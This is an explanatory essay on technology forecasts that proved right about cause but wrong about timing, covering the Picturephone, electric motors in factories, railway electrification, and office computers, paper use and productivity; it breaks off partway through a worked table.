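# Forecasts That Were Right About the Mechanism and Wrong About the Timing

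## What it means to be right about the mechanism and wrong about the timing

A technology forecast predicts whether someone will invent a machine or technique, how well it will work, when it will arrive, or how quickly people will adopt it. Governments and companies use these forecasts to decide where to put money and research. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) traces the modern discipline to a 1945 study for the US Army Air Forces, which surveyed the inventions of the war and what they might lead to.

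Most such forecasts contain two claims. A mechanism claim is a statement that a given cause will produce a given effect, with no date attached, such as "People will make video calls once the equipment is cheap and their friends have it." A timing claim is a statement of when the effect will reach a given level, such as "A million people will make video calls by 1980." It depends on a mechanism claim, which the forecaster may never spell out. People seldom separate the two, so when the date passes and little has happened, critics tend to reject the mechanism along with the date. The forecaster tends to reply that the effect is only late, which may be true or may be an excuse.

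### The Picturephone

In 1964 AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, exhibited the Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a small screen, at the New York World's Fair. Five years later Julius Molnar, executive vice president of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, introduced the coming commercial service in *The Picture of the Future*, a special issue of the laboratory's magazine. He predicted that before the turn of the century the Picturephone would "displace today's means of communication" and make many trips unnecessary. The stated reason was that a face conveys information a voice does not, such as a smile, a dropped jaw or a failure to react. Regular users inside the company had agreed that they learned more from a picture call than from an ordinary one. Molnar's colleagues expected large corporations to buy first and households to follow gradually.

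AT&T also made dated sales forecasts, though later accounts differ on the numbers. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. Digital Trends gives 50,000 sets in 25 cities for 1975 and also a million for 1980. Carey and Elton's *When Media Are New* (2010) puts the forecast for the mid-1980s at two million.

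Every version was far too high, so the disagreement hardly matters. Commercial service opened in downtown Pittsburgh on 1 July 1970, and a year later the whole city had 33 Picturephones. AT&T conceded that general use in homes would probably have to wait until the 1990s, and in 1973 it gave up trying to sell the service nationwide, having spent about half a billion dollars. Total sales came to a few hundred, according to NYU's online exhibit *The PicturePhone*. Even the lowest of the figures for 1975 was about a hundred times too high.

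AT&T tried again in 1992 with a $1,500 colour model, which also failed. By the mid-2000s anyone with a computer, broadband and a cheap webcam could make video calls at almost no cost, but Carey and Elton judged around 2010 that the technology still had very little significance for everyday communication. When Carnegie Mellon University marked the fiftieth anniversary of the Pittsburgh launch in June 2020, FaceTime, Skype and Zoom were widely available. Hackaday's *Where Are Our Video Phones* (2022) credits the pandemic with making video calls prominent for just about everyone. It also notes that these calls run over the data network on computers and mobile phones, whereas AT&T had planned a special set on the telephone network.

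Video calls did become routine, about twenty years after Molnar's deadline and about fifty after the Pittsburgh launch.

### Four ways to be right or wrong

Since the mechanism claim and the timing claim can each be right or wrong, a forecast can end in one of four ways.

| Mechanism claim | Timing claim | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The stated cause produces the effect at about the stated time | Components on a computer chip, 1965 to 1975 |
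| Right | Wrong | The stated cause produces the effect, but much later or much sooner | Pocket computers |
| Wrong | Right | The effect arrives on time from some other cause | Satellite telephones |
| Wrong | Wrong | The stated cause never produces the effect | The Rocket Belt |

In 1965, Gordon Moore forecast that chipmakers would keep doubling the number of components on a chip for the next ten years, and they did so roughly on schedule.

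*Not even wrong* (2020), by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, discusses pocket computers and the Bell Rocket Belt. Apple's Newton and IBM's Simon, two handheld computers of the 1990s, flopped. But chips were getting cheaper and faster at a steady rate, so anyone could have worked out that a useful pocket computer would come eventually. The Rocket Belt, a rocket worn on the back, flew for 21 seconds and burned almost a litre of fuel a second. Half an hour in the air would have taken nearly two tonnes. No foreseeable development would have fixed that, as engineers knew in 1962, so a forecast of commuting by rocket belt would have been wrong whatever date it gave.

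A forecast can also predict that a change will come later than it does. In the 1980s the consultancy McKinsey reportedly told AT&T that the mobile phone market would total 900,000 subscribers by 2000. AT&T left the business, and about a decade later spent $16 billion to re-enter it. McKinsey was right about the mechanism, that people would pay to carry a telephone, but it badly underestimated how many would do so and how soon.

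Forecasts that get the effect and its timing right but the cause wrong are harder to find, because nobody complains about them. Satellite telephones come close to being an example. In 1998 Wall Street analysts agreed on a forecast of 30 million satellite subscribers by 2006. The first company to launch the service went bankrupt the next year, and by 2006 only about half a million people used it. But the analysts had expected people to want a telephone that worked wherever they went, and by 2006 far more than 30 million people had something close to that through cellular towers. Someone who had forecast only that tens of millions of people would phone from almost anywhere by 2006 would have looked accurate without having learned anything true about satellites.

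### From capability to diffusion

When a forecast gets the timing wrong, the error lies at a particular stage: capability, application, adoption or diffusion. A capability is what a technology can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it. An application is a product or working method built on a capability. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use the technology, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through an economy. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes much the same stages for artificial intelligence in *AI as Normal Technology*. A language model is a capability, a code editor that runs on the model is an application, and individuals who build simple apps with the editor are early adopters.

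Video calling worked decades before it was widely used. On 9 April 1930, Bell Labs let journalists in two Manhattan buildings see and hear each other over a wire. In a foreword to *The Picturephone System* (1971), a special issue of AT&T's technical journal, Jack Baird wrote that engineers had shown video calling could work long before the technology existed to make it practical, and he dated that technology to the 1960s. Businesses could rent a set from 1970, but mass adoption took roughly another half-century.

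The share of households that own a new product usually follows what forecasters call an S-curve. It stays just above zero at first, climbs steeply after some threshold, and flattens as it nears a ceiling. The sociologist Everett Rogers used the term critical mass for the point where adoption starts to sustain itself. When a product connects people, each new owner makes it more useful to the others. A picture telephone is useless to its first owner, so early buyers have the least reason to buy.

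Carey and Elton think the crucial question about any S-curve is how long the flat stretch at the start will last, which can be a few years or many decades. Americans could buy black-and-white television sets from late 1946, and by the mid-1950s more than half of households had one. Inventors demonstrated the fax machine in the middle of the nineteenth century, before the telephone existed, but machines of different makes could not communicate until the industry settled on a common standard in 1983. S-curves also level off at different heights. Television peaked at 98 per cent of American households, and cable television at about two-thirds.

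The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its use reaching a stated level, so both the start date and the level need to be specified. For video calls, the lag until "just about everyone" used them is ninety years measured from 1930, or fifty measured from 1970. It is shorter still if the level is AT&T's million users, which video calling surely passed well before 2020. Many arguments about whether a forecast was "basically right" are really about which start date and level of use to choose.

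### The chance of an effect by a given year

The two claims combine in a simple formula. Let *M* stand for the mechanism being real, and let *D* stand for the delay before the effect reaches the stated level. Then

P(effect by year T) = P(M) × P(D is short enough to end by T, given M)

The chance that the effect happens by year T is the chance that the mechanism is real, multiplied by the chance that, if it is real, the delay is short enough.

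Suppose two forecasters each give a technology a 20 per cent chance of wide use within ten years. The first thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the mechanism is real, but only a 25 per cent chance that a real mechanism would finish its work in ten years. The second thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the mechanism is real, but is sure that ten years would be enough if it is. Over thirty years, the first might raise the chance of finishing to 90 per cent, which gives a 72 per cent chance of wide use, while the second would stay at 20 per cent. Their published ten-year forecasts match even though they disagree about both the mechanism and the timing, and an investor or minister planning thirty years ahead would want to know which of them to believe.

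The formula also limits how confident anyone can be about a date, because the product can't exceed the smaller of the two probabilities. A forecaster who is 95 per cent sure of the mechanism and 60 per cent sure of the schedule can be only 57 per cent sure of the forecast as a whole, though enthusiasts tend to quote the 95 per cent figure.

A subtler mistake is to set the mechanism's probability to one without noticing. Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, found this assumption in standard methods. One estimates future sales from the growth curves of earlier products, and another from how household spending changes with income. Both assume that the product will succeed, so they give at best an upper bound. Elton thought the key problem was to estimate the chance of any significant demand within a suitable period. That chance is the entire right-hand side of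 the formula, and Elton doubted that anyone could estimate it with confidence for a new service.

The formula leaves out the chance that the stated mechanism fails and something else produces the effect in time. Where that is plausible, as it was with satellite telephones, a forecaster has to add it.

### Judging a case

Judging a past forecast requires establishing who predicted what, by what date and from what stated cause, then what happened and whether the cause operated as described. Most of this can be looked up, though secondhand figures need some care. AT&T's own publications preserve Molnar's prediction word for word, but the sales numbers come from later accounts that contradict one another. Deciding whether the cause operated as described takes more judgement, and informed people disagreed about this for decades in the case of the Picturephone.

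A. Michael Noll, a former AT&T manager, thought the mechanism behind video phone forecasts was wrong. In *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), he concluded that most customers had little need to see the person they were calling, and that neither technology nor cost had much to do with the failure. When he polled lecture audiences, some people said they would like to see the other person on a call, very few wanted to be seen, and a number said they would pay extra not to have the service. In *Prospects for video telephony* (1995), Kraut and Fish replied that Noll overstated the failure. They argued that costs and technical standards were improving, that people in recent trials had kept using video phones, and that the main use at home would probably be routine social calls.

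For the next fifteen years, the evidence mostly supported Noll. Prices fell to almost nothing, but people still made few video calls. One industry watcher guessed in the 2000s that white-collar workers did 500 to 1,000 times as much conferencing by voice as by video. The September 2001 attacks and the SARS outbreak both disrupted air travel, but they increased video meetings only briefly. A trial in the 1970s had already cast doubt on Molnar's idea that picture calls would replace trips. AT&T linked a jail annex in Phoenix, Arizona, with the public defender's office, and the lawyers talked to their clients more but visited them as often as before.

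In 2020, events happened in the reverse of the order Molnar had described: the trips stopped first, and then video calls replaced them. This was possible because nearly everyone already owned a camera, a screen and a fast connection, bought for other reasons. Kraut and Fish look much better after that than Noll does. Even so, Molnar was only partly right about the mechanism. People do value seeing each other enough for video calls to become ordinary once the equipment costs them nothing extra. But the record does not support the stronger claim that the added information in a face would by itself displace the telephone and errands.

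Whether a forecast was wrong or only early also depends on how broadly one reads it. Elton distinguished a particular product from its class and pointed out that any one product is more likely to fail than the whole class, since the class fails only if every product in it does. AT&T's forecast was wrong if it was about the Picturephone, and decades early if it was about video calling. A forecaster who predicted that a product would succeed and later claims credit for the success of its class is claiming credit for a different forecast.

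These eight cases can't show how common it is to be right about a mechanism and wrong about its timing. The Picturephone and the seven cases that follow were chosen because people already know how they ended. Forecasts that came true on schedule make dull stories, and those that never came true are usually forgotten. Carey and Elton note that detailed accounts of failed products are scarce, partly because those responsible often try to bury the evidence. The share of late successes among these eight therefore reflects which stories people like to retell, not how often such forecasts come true late. The cases do let a reader examine how a delay came about and check whether the forecaster's stated cause had anything to do with the eventual result.

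## Electric motors in factories, 1885 to 1930

Makers of electric motors had satisfied customers almost from the start, and by 1901 engineers could explain why the motor was better than the steam engine. Even so, motors took about 35 years to supply half the power that drove machinery in American factories.

*Doom of Steam Power*, an article in the New York Mail and Express of 17 October 1885, carried the subheading "Electric Motors Crowding Engines on Every Side". It described electricity as much better than steam and listed what electricity already ran, including trains, elevators, printing presses and sewing machines. The headline gave no date, though "crowding" suggests a change already well under way. In 1889, motors supplied about 0.3 per cent of the power driving factory machinery.

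Later predictions came from people with more experience of motors at work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a history that draws on the engineering journals of the time, quotes two of them. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had installed electric drive. Their output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers, which implied that other factories could expect similar gains. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that "individual drive will soon be adopted for even very small machines", meaning that every machine would have its own motor. This took about twenty years.

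### From one motor to many

In a typical factory of the 1880s, one large steam engine or water wheel turned line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried power through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. Other belts ran from the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and from those down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. If a line shaft broke, all the machines in a room stopped. The whole system ran from morning until night, however few machines were working. Engineers of the time estimated that turning the shafts used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

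Manufacturers first replaced the engine with a motor and left everything else alone, a setup Devine calls electric line shaft drive. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The current came from a dam upriver. This arrangement was profitable where cheap power was available at a distance, or in workshops that would otherwise have run a small, inefficient steam engine. A large factory with an efficient engine had little reason to change.

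From the 1890s some firms moved to group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn roughly a mile of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor. Managers could shut down one department while the others worked, and put departments where a single main shaft could not easily reach. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with workshops in six separate wings. Group drive remained a major method through the First World War, and an engineer at General Electric was still recommending it for many uses in 1926.

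Under unit drive, each machine had its own motor, which eliminated the shafts. This usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive because it needed more motor capacity, often five to seven times as much. A motor driving a group could be sized for the group's average load, since the machines rarely all worked hard at once, but a motor driving one machine had to handle that machine's heaviest work. A few manufacturers used unit drive before 1900, but it became the most common method only in the late 1910s and the 1920s.

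Nobody kept statistics on which arrangement factories used, so Devine dates the change from indirect evidence, such as what engineers were still debating and what kinds of machines toolmakers sold. Total factory horsepower supports this dating. It grew roughly in step with factory capital until about 1920 and then much faster, as it would if firms had begun buying several times as much motor capacity for the same machines.

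### Why a motor on each machine raised output

At first, salesmen promised savings on coal. An engineer at the motor maker Crocker-Wheeler recalled that many factories had bought electric motors because the firm promised to cut their coal bills by 20 to 60 per cent. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even at the top of that range, a factory that saved a quarter of its fuel would have cut its costs by less than 1 per cent.

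An output gain of the size Crocker reported was worth far more. A factory that makes 20 per cent more with the same building, machines and workers needs about a sixth less of each per unit.

Most of that gain came from the layout of the factory. Once machines no longer had to line up under a shaft, managers could arrange them in the order of the work, so that materials moved steadily forward, and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. This saved time because workers spent much of their day moving things. At an engineering meeting in 1895, one speaker said that getting heavy work in and out of a machine often took longer than cutting it. Motors also held a steadier speed than belts, which slipped, and a breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole room. With motors, the US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent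 of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power.

Crocker's figures came from manufacturers who chose to report their results, and those with disappointing results may have kept quiet. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) provides a better test. It uses state records of North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926 to follow individual cotton mills over time, comparing changes in mills that electrified with changes in mills that did not. This reduces the risk of crediting motors with the success of mills that were already better run. Electrified mills increased their output and productivity relative to the others. Extra capital and energy explained relatively little of the rise in output per worker, and the mills had neither moved to better products nor added night shifts. Better organisation of the work is the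 most likely remaining explanation, although the records don't show how the mills arranged their machines.

The early salesmen correctly predicted that factories would want motors, but they were mostly wrong about the reason. By 1901 Crocker had also identified the correct reason, about twenty years before the productivity surge.

### Why the surge waited until the 1920s

Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* compiles figures for the power used to drive machinery and for output per hour of work. The table shows electric motors' share of total horsepower, and output per hour rescaled so that 1889 is 100.

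| Year | Electric motors' share of power driving machinery | Steam engines driving machinery directly, million horsepower | Output per hour worked (1889 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 4.6 | 100 |
| 1899 | 4.8% | 8.0 | 115 |
| 1909 | 25% | 12.0 | 131 |
| 1919 | 53% | 11.5 | 147 |
| 1929 | 78% | 6.9 | 254 |

The number of steam engines was still growing more than twenty years after the newspaper predicted their end. In 1939 they drove 4.2 million horsepower of machinery directly, almost as much as in 1889. Steam turbines in power stations also generated much of the electricity that the new motors used.

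Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3 per cent a year from 1889 to 1919 and by 3.1 per cent a year from 1919 to 1953. The increase was sharper at first, with growth of about 5.6 per cent a year in the 1920s.

The economist Paul David gave the best-known explanation for the delay in a 1990 article that compared electric motors with computers. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) restates his argument that factories electrified slowly before the 1920s largely because it did not pay to replace plants that still worked.

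An owner could have good reason to keep an old shaft-driven factory even when an electric one was the better choice for a new building. Suppose the old factory makes a product for $90 a unit in running costs, while a new electric factory would cost $75 a unit to run plus $20 a unit for the building and equipment, or $95 in all. The owner has already paid for the old factory, so keeping it is $5 a unit cheaper. Someone building from scratch would have to pay for either kind. If a new shaft-driven factory also cost $20 a unit to build, its total would be $110, and the electric factory would be $15 a unit cheaper.

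Many owners added motors to old plants, but this left most of the layout unchanged. Economists call the new buildings, rearranged machines and retrained workers complementary investment, meaning the things a technology needs before it becomes profitable. David and Wright argue that the favourable investment climate of the 1920s let firms build plants designed for unit drive from the start.

In the same 1904 discussion in which Dunn said "soon", another engineer, F. B. Duncan, argued that there would be no permanent advance until toolmakers redesigned their machines around the motor. That year several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their models for unit drive. A 1928 textbook still called building the motor into the machine a "trend". The need to redesign the tools was one of the main causes of the delay, and a careful reader of the 1904 discussion could have used Duncan's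 argument to doubt Dunn's timing.

Many factories also lacked a cheap supply of current. In 1909 manufacturers generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, so changing to motors often meant running a power plant too. By 1919 they bought the electricity for 57 per cent of their motor capacity from utilities, whose prices fell substantially in real terms after about 1914. Damron found that factories near a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres. Damron also found that steam-powered factories electrified more readily than water-powered ones, which fits David's argument about money already spent, and that corporations electrified more readily than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise capital more easily.

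Other historians have challenged the emphasis on old plants. Goldfarb (2005), in *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, studied city transport, printing and papermaking and found that the long lags came from technical problems particular to each use. Once engineers had solved them, electrification generally went quickly. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, compared industries that used a lot of power with those that used little, in American counties near hydroelectric plants and farther away. Near the plants, productivity in the power-intensive industries was already growing faster by 1900. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, those industries also had more capital and a different mix of jobs. So the benefits came quickly where power was cheap, even though they took longer to reach the country as a whole.

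This finding makes it hard to argue that factories needed decades just to learn how to reorganise. It fits better with David's point about old plants. If cheap hydropower reduced the electric factory's cost in the example from $95 to below $90, even the owner of the old factory would switch. Britain's experience also suggests that the supply of power mattered a great deal. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories had caught up with American ones in their use of electric power.

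### How much of the 1920s gain was due to electricity

Output per hour rose by about 72 per cent in the 1920s, too much for motors alone to explain. Even if every factory in the country had gained 30 per cent from motors in that decade, more than half of the rise would need another explanation.

David and Wright think that electrification and changes in the labour market reinforced each other. The First World War and then the immigration laws of the early 1920s cut off a flow of more than a million European immigrants a year. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep them. David and Wright also point out that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of industries, which suggests broad causes rather than a few lucky inventions.

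Economists usually measure the gain by total factor productivity, the growth in output that remains after they account for increases in labour and capital. Damron reports that earlier studies, including David's, credited electrification with between a quarter and a half of this growth in manufacturing from 1919 to 1929. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) estimate its share for the whole economy at 14 per cent, or 0.23 of 1.63 percentage points a year, in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*. Their figure includes the benefits to factories that merely used electric motors, which they estimated by testing whether productivity accelerated more in industries where motor power grew faster.

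Different denominators explain only part of the gap between the two results. Manufacturing produced about three-quarters of the economy's productivity growth in the 1920s, so a quarter to a half of its gain would be about 19 to 38 per cent of the total. Bakker and colleagues' estimate is still lower. They warn that there is no agreed way to measure such indirect benefits, and they give more weight to an educated workforce, industrial research and the competition that drove weak firms out of business. Ristuccia and Solomou compared five countries in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (2014) and found that the gains from electric power varied widely, with no general boost to productivity.

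Damron's mills are good evidence that motors raised productivity in the factories that installed them. The size of electricity's contribution to the national surge is much less certain, and a forecaster who predicted the whole surge from motors alone would have been partly lucky.

### Steam on the railways

In the 1890s people made equally confident forecasts about trains. According to a note reprinted in The Spectator's *One hundred years ago* (1991), Thomas Edison announced in Pittsburgh in November 1891 that his plan to replace steam with electricity on railways was ready. A stationary engine would send current along a rail between the tracks, and a mechanism under the cars would pick it up. Edison was sure trains would reach 100 miles an hour and saw no reason they shouldn't reach 200. He thought the financier Henry Villard would run trains between Milwaukee and Chicago and, if they succeeded,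 gradually extend the system across the Northern Pacific railway. In 1894 the Albany Times Union's *Steam Beaten*, subheaded "Electricity is Surely the Coming Motor Power", reported that Chauncey Depew, president of the New York Central Railroad, expected trains to run between Albany and New York City in two hours.

Steam locomotives kept hauling most American main-line trains for another half-century. Diesel-electric locomotives then replaced them, mostly between the mid-1940s and the late 1950s. A diesel-electric carries its own oil-burning engine, which turns a generator that feeds electric motors on the axles. Electric motors did end up turning the wheels, but most American main lines never supplied the power as Edison had forecast, from a stationary engine through a conductor along the track.

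Old factories explain the slow spread of electric motors, because manufacturers chose electric drive when they built new plants in the 1920s. Old locomotives don't explain the slow electrification of American railways in the same way, because the railways mostly bought diesels when they replaced their steam locomotives. A railway has to pay for wires or a live rail along every mile of track, however many trains use it, and many American lines were long and lightly used. The Milwaukee Road, a competitor of the Northern Pacific, had electrified about 650 miles of its route to the Pacific by 1920, but it gave up electric running in the 1970s and used diesels instead. Edison's forecast was therefore wrong for American main lines, except for busy routes such as New York to Washington, which the Pennsylvania Railroad electrified in the 1930s.

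In countries with busier railways, the forecast came true, but late. The Spectator's writer had calculated that a train going 100 miles an hour would get from London to Edinburgh in four hours. British Rail finished electrifying that route in 1991, and its fastest trains then took about four hours. Amtrak's trains between Albany and New York run on diesel for most of the way and still take more than two hours.

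## Computers in the office

In 1970 American office workers typed on paper and filed paper copies in cabinets. People who designed computers expected a screen on every desk to greatly reduce the use of paper and help office workers get far more done. Both effects arrived late. In the meantime offices used more paper than ever, and economists could find almost no gain in output.

### Screens instead of paper

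In June 1971, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) wrote forecasts for the company's planners, *PARC Papers for Pendery and Planning Purposes* (Damouth, Urbach and colleagues, 1971). Alan Kay described the minimum a buyer in 1980 would accept: a flat, portable display weighing under ten pounds, with a million pixels, for about the price of a television set. He wrote that by 1980 the computer display should be "well on its way towards supplanting paper".

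Kay reasoned that new products often take about five years to get from first idea to market, so nobody needed to invent the display of the 1980s before 1975. Portable computers with flat colour screens of roughly the resolution he predicted did not reach the shops until the second half of the 1990s, and they cost several thousand dollars. Even if they had appeared on time, offices would still have had to buy them and change how they worked, and Kay's five-year estimate did not include the time for that.

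In another paper in the same packet, Gary Starkweather, who was developing the laser printer, agreed that screens might be "the ultimate answer" but thought the change more likely "at the end of the century or later". Xerox's planners thus received two forecasts with the same mechanism but predicted dates about twenty years apart.

James Mitchell's contribution, on the office of the future, shows how far computing capability was ahead of everything else. Mitchell wrote it on a screen, using an editing system at the Stanford Research Institute, but Xerox circulated it on paper. Equipping an office this way would have cost $3,000 to $4,000 a worker in 1971, and Mitchell expected that to fall to $500 or $600 by the 1980s. Xerox's own office workstation, the Star, cost more than $16,000 when it came out in 1981.

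BusinessWeek's *The Office of the Future* (1975) brought these ideas to a wider public. In it, George Pake, the head of PARC, predicted that by 1995 he would have a screen and keyboard on his desk and would use them to call up documents and read his mail. His prediction was correct, including the date. According to The New York Review of Books, one in four American workers used a computer in mid-1987, and one in two did by the late 1990s. Pake was more cautious about paper, saying only that he didn't know how much of it he would want.

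Vincent Giuliano of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little expected that business use of paper for records and correspondence would be declining by 1980 and that most record-handling would be electronic by 1990.

Evelyn Berezin disagreed with such dates in the same article. She ran Redactron, which had more text-editing typewriters in use than any firm except IBM, so she had a commercial reason to promise a quick change. But she said that it "always takes longer than we expect" to change how people do business. Her evidence was that the data-processing industry of the 1950s had thought the whole world would move to computers by 1960. Forecasters call past cases used this way a reference class. Berezin's contained only one case, but it led to a more accurate forecast than Giuliano's knowledge of the machines did.

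*The Paperless Office of the Future, Still*, by Gil Press, collects these forecasts and later assessments of them. In one assessment, The Economist reported in 2008 that world consumption of office paper had more than doubled in the last two decades of the twentieth century, and that American office workers' use of it had been falling since 2001. The decline Giuliano predicted therefore came about twenty-one years late, while Starkweather's date, though vague, was a good one.

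World output of graphic paper peaked later, in about 2007, at more than 150 million tonnes. By 2023 it had fallen to 84 million, the lowest since 1987, according to Farming News' *Global forest products facts and figures 2023 shows fall in global trade*. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counts newsprint and magazine paper in this category as well as office paper, and some of the fall is due to people giving up newspapers, which has little to do with offices.

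The decline has continued in North America. Fastmarkets' *Is printing paper a dying business?* puts demand for printing and writing paper there at 10.3 million tons in 2024, and at an annual rate of 9.5 million in June 2025. American purchases of uncoated free sheet, the ordinary office grade, were 5 per cent lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, according to Lesprom's *U.S. printing-writing paper shipments drop 14% in May 2026*. Offices are still not paperless and buy a great deal of paper, but their use of it has been declining for about 25 years.

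### Why offices printed more before they printed less

Kay and Giuliano expected the screen to compete with the printed page, but for about two decades it mostly helped people produce printed pages. *Remembering the Office of the Future* (Haigh, 2006) describes the result as a hybrid, in which people wrote documents on personal computers and then usually passed them round on paper. Printing had become so easy that people printed almost anything. The Christian Science Monitor's *What ever happened to the paperless office?* reports that better desktop printers and a booming economy helped raise paper sales by 6 to 7 per cent a year in the early to mid-1990s.

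The forecaster Paul Saffo offered an explanation for this in a 1989 essay, which compared the information industry to a piñata, with a paper shell around an electronic core. The core was growing faster than the shell, so the share of information on paper fell while the amount of paper rose. For example, an office might produce 100 documents a month and print 80 of them. If computers let it produce 1,000 and it prints 200, the printed share drops from 80 per cent to 20 per cent, but the office uses two and a half times as much paper. Giuliano's claim that most records would be electronic could therefore come true while the claim about paper use failed.

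Cost held back electronic records too. According to two IBM researchers quoted by Press, digital storage became cheaper than paper in 1996. A firm that followed Giuliano's schedule would have moved its records before doing so saved any money on storage.

Paper also suited some kinds of work better than the screens of the time did. In 1993 the advertising executive Jay Chiat tried to force the change at the agency Chiat/Day by taking away desks and filing cabinets. The Christian Science Monitor reports that employees kept their paper in their car trunks and pulled it around the office on toy wagons. Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper argued in *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2002) that people kept using paper because they knew they couldn't do their jobs without it. This was a fair account of the previous thirty years, but American office workers had begun to use less paper about a year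 before the book came out.

The workers seem to have changed more than the machines around 2001. A paper-market analyst told the Monitor in the mid-2000s that 47 per cent of the workforce had entered the job market after computers reached offices. They were comfortable leaving a document on a screen. If a working life lasts about forty years, half the workforce is replaced in twenty, so a change that depends on new workers takes decades even when the equipment is ready. A weak market for white-collar jobs also held down paper sales in those years, though it can't explain why each remaining worker used less.

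The claim about the mechanism was right in the long run, but it did not account for printers. Someone who believed Kay in 1971 and sold shares in paper companies would have been wrong about the direction of paper sales for thirty years, a more serious error than being late.

### The missing productivity gains

Giuliano's colleagues in the office-equipment business promised higher output as well as less paper. A Stanford Research Institute economist told BusinessWeek that firms invested about $2,000 a year in equipment for each office worker, compared with $25,000 for each manufacturing employee. The obvious inference was that office workers would produce more with more equipment.

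The article also gave the main reason for doubt. Offices had to reorganise to get more out of the new machines, starting with the traditional pairing of one secretary with one boss, which neither wanted to give up. An IBM vice-president said, only half joking, that people would adapt nicely if someone broke their arms.

About 40 per cent of American businesses invested in computers in 1977, and more than 80 per cent did by the late 1990s. But growth in output per hour of work slowed from 3.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. In a 1987 book review, *We'd better watch out*, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists have since called this mismatch the Solow paradox, or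 the productivity paradox.

One answer is that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much, a position that Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, lists among the common explanations. The arithmetic is simple. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of national income multiplied by how fast it is growing. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that from 1987 to 1993 computer hardware earned about 0.9 per cent of income and grew by 17 per cent a year, while software earned about 0.7 per cent and grew by 15 per cent. So

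0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 ≈ 0.26

or about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year. That is worth having, but it's far too little to offset a slowdown of more than two points.

Another answer is that the statistics missed the gains. If official figures overstate price rises, they understate real output. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, checked whether this error was large enough to explain the slowdown. Total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1929 to 1966 and by 0.04 per cent from 1966 to 1989. Even if a generous correction of 0.6 to 1.1 points is added to the later period alone, its growth rate remains below that of the earlier period. It is also hard to see why the error would have begun only in 1966. David thought the growing variety of new products might have made the problem worse,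 because the official indexes were slow to include them, but this could not account for the whole slowdown.

David and Wright find another explanation in the personal computer itself. In the 1970s many offices bought word processors, machines built for a single task. Personal computers displaced them in the mid-1980s because they were more flexible. The new machines made reports look better and let people write more of them, but did little to change how a department organised its work. Large firms often used them as terminals for the mainframe and kept paying for both. David and Wright compare this with factories that added electric motors and left the old line shafts in place.

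### Returns that grow over several years

The national figures average together firms that used computers well and firms that didn't. *Computing Productivity* (2003), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, compares the growth of each firm's stock of computers with the growth of its productivity, over periods of one to seven years, for 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, extra computers raised output by about as much as they cost, as an ordinary investment would. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large.

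If computers make up 1 per cent of a firm's costs, a 10 per cent increase in computers would raise output by about 0.1 per cent in the first year, and by as much as 0.5 per cent over seven years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt argue that firms which buy computers also spend years on retraining, new software and reorganisation, and that much of the return comes from those changes. Some firms were already gaining before 1995, while the national statistics showed almost no gain.

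Yearly figures for a firm's computers contain errors that distort a one-year comparison more than a seven-year one, so part of the increase Brynjolfsson and Hitt found may come from those errors. They studied changes within each firm, as Damron did with the cotton mills, but a firm that was already improving may also have bought more computers.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how such slow returns affect the official statistics. When a firm redesigns its work, it uses labour to create something valuable, but statisticians don't count the redesign as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, tracing a J shape.

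Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce $10 million of goods a year. It buys computers and for two years moves ten workers from production to redesigning how the firm operates. Those ten would otherwise have produced about $1 million of goods a year, so the redesign is worth that much a year if it is valued at the output given up. From the third year everyone is back in production, and the new methods raise output by 15 per cent.

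| Year | Goods produced | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
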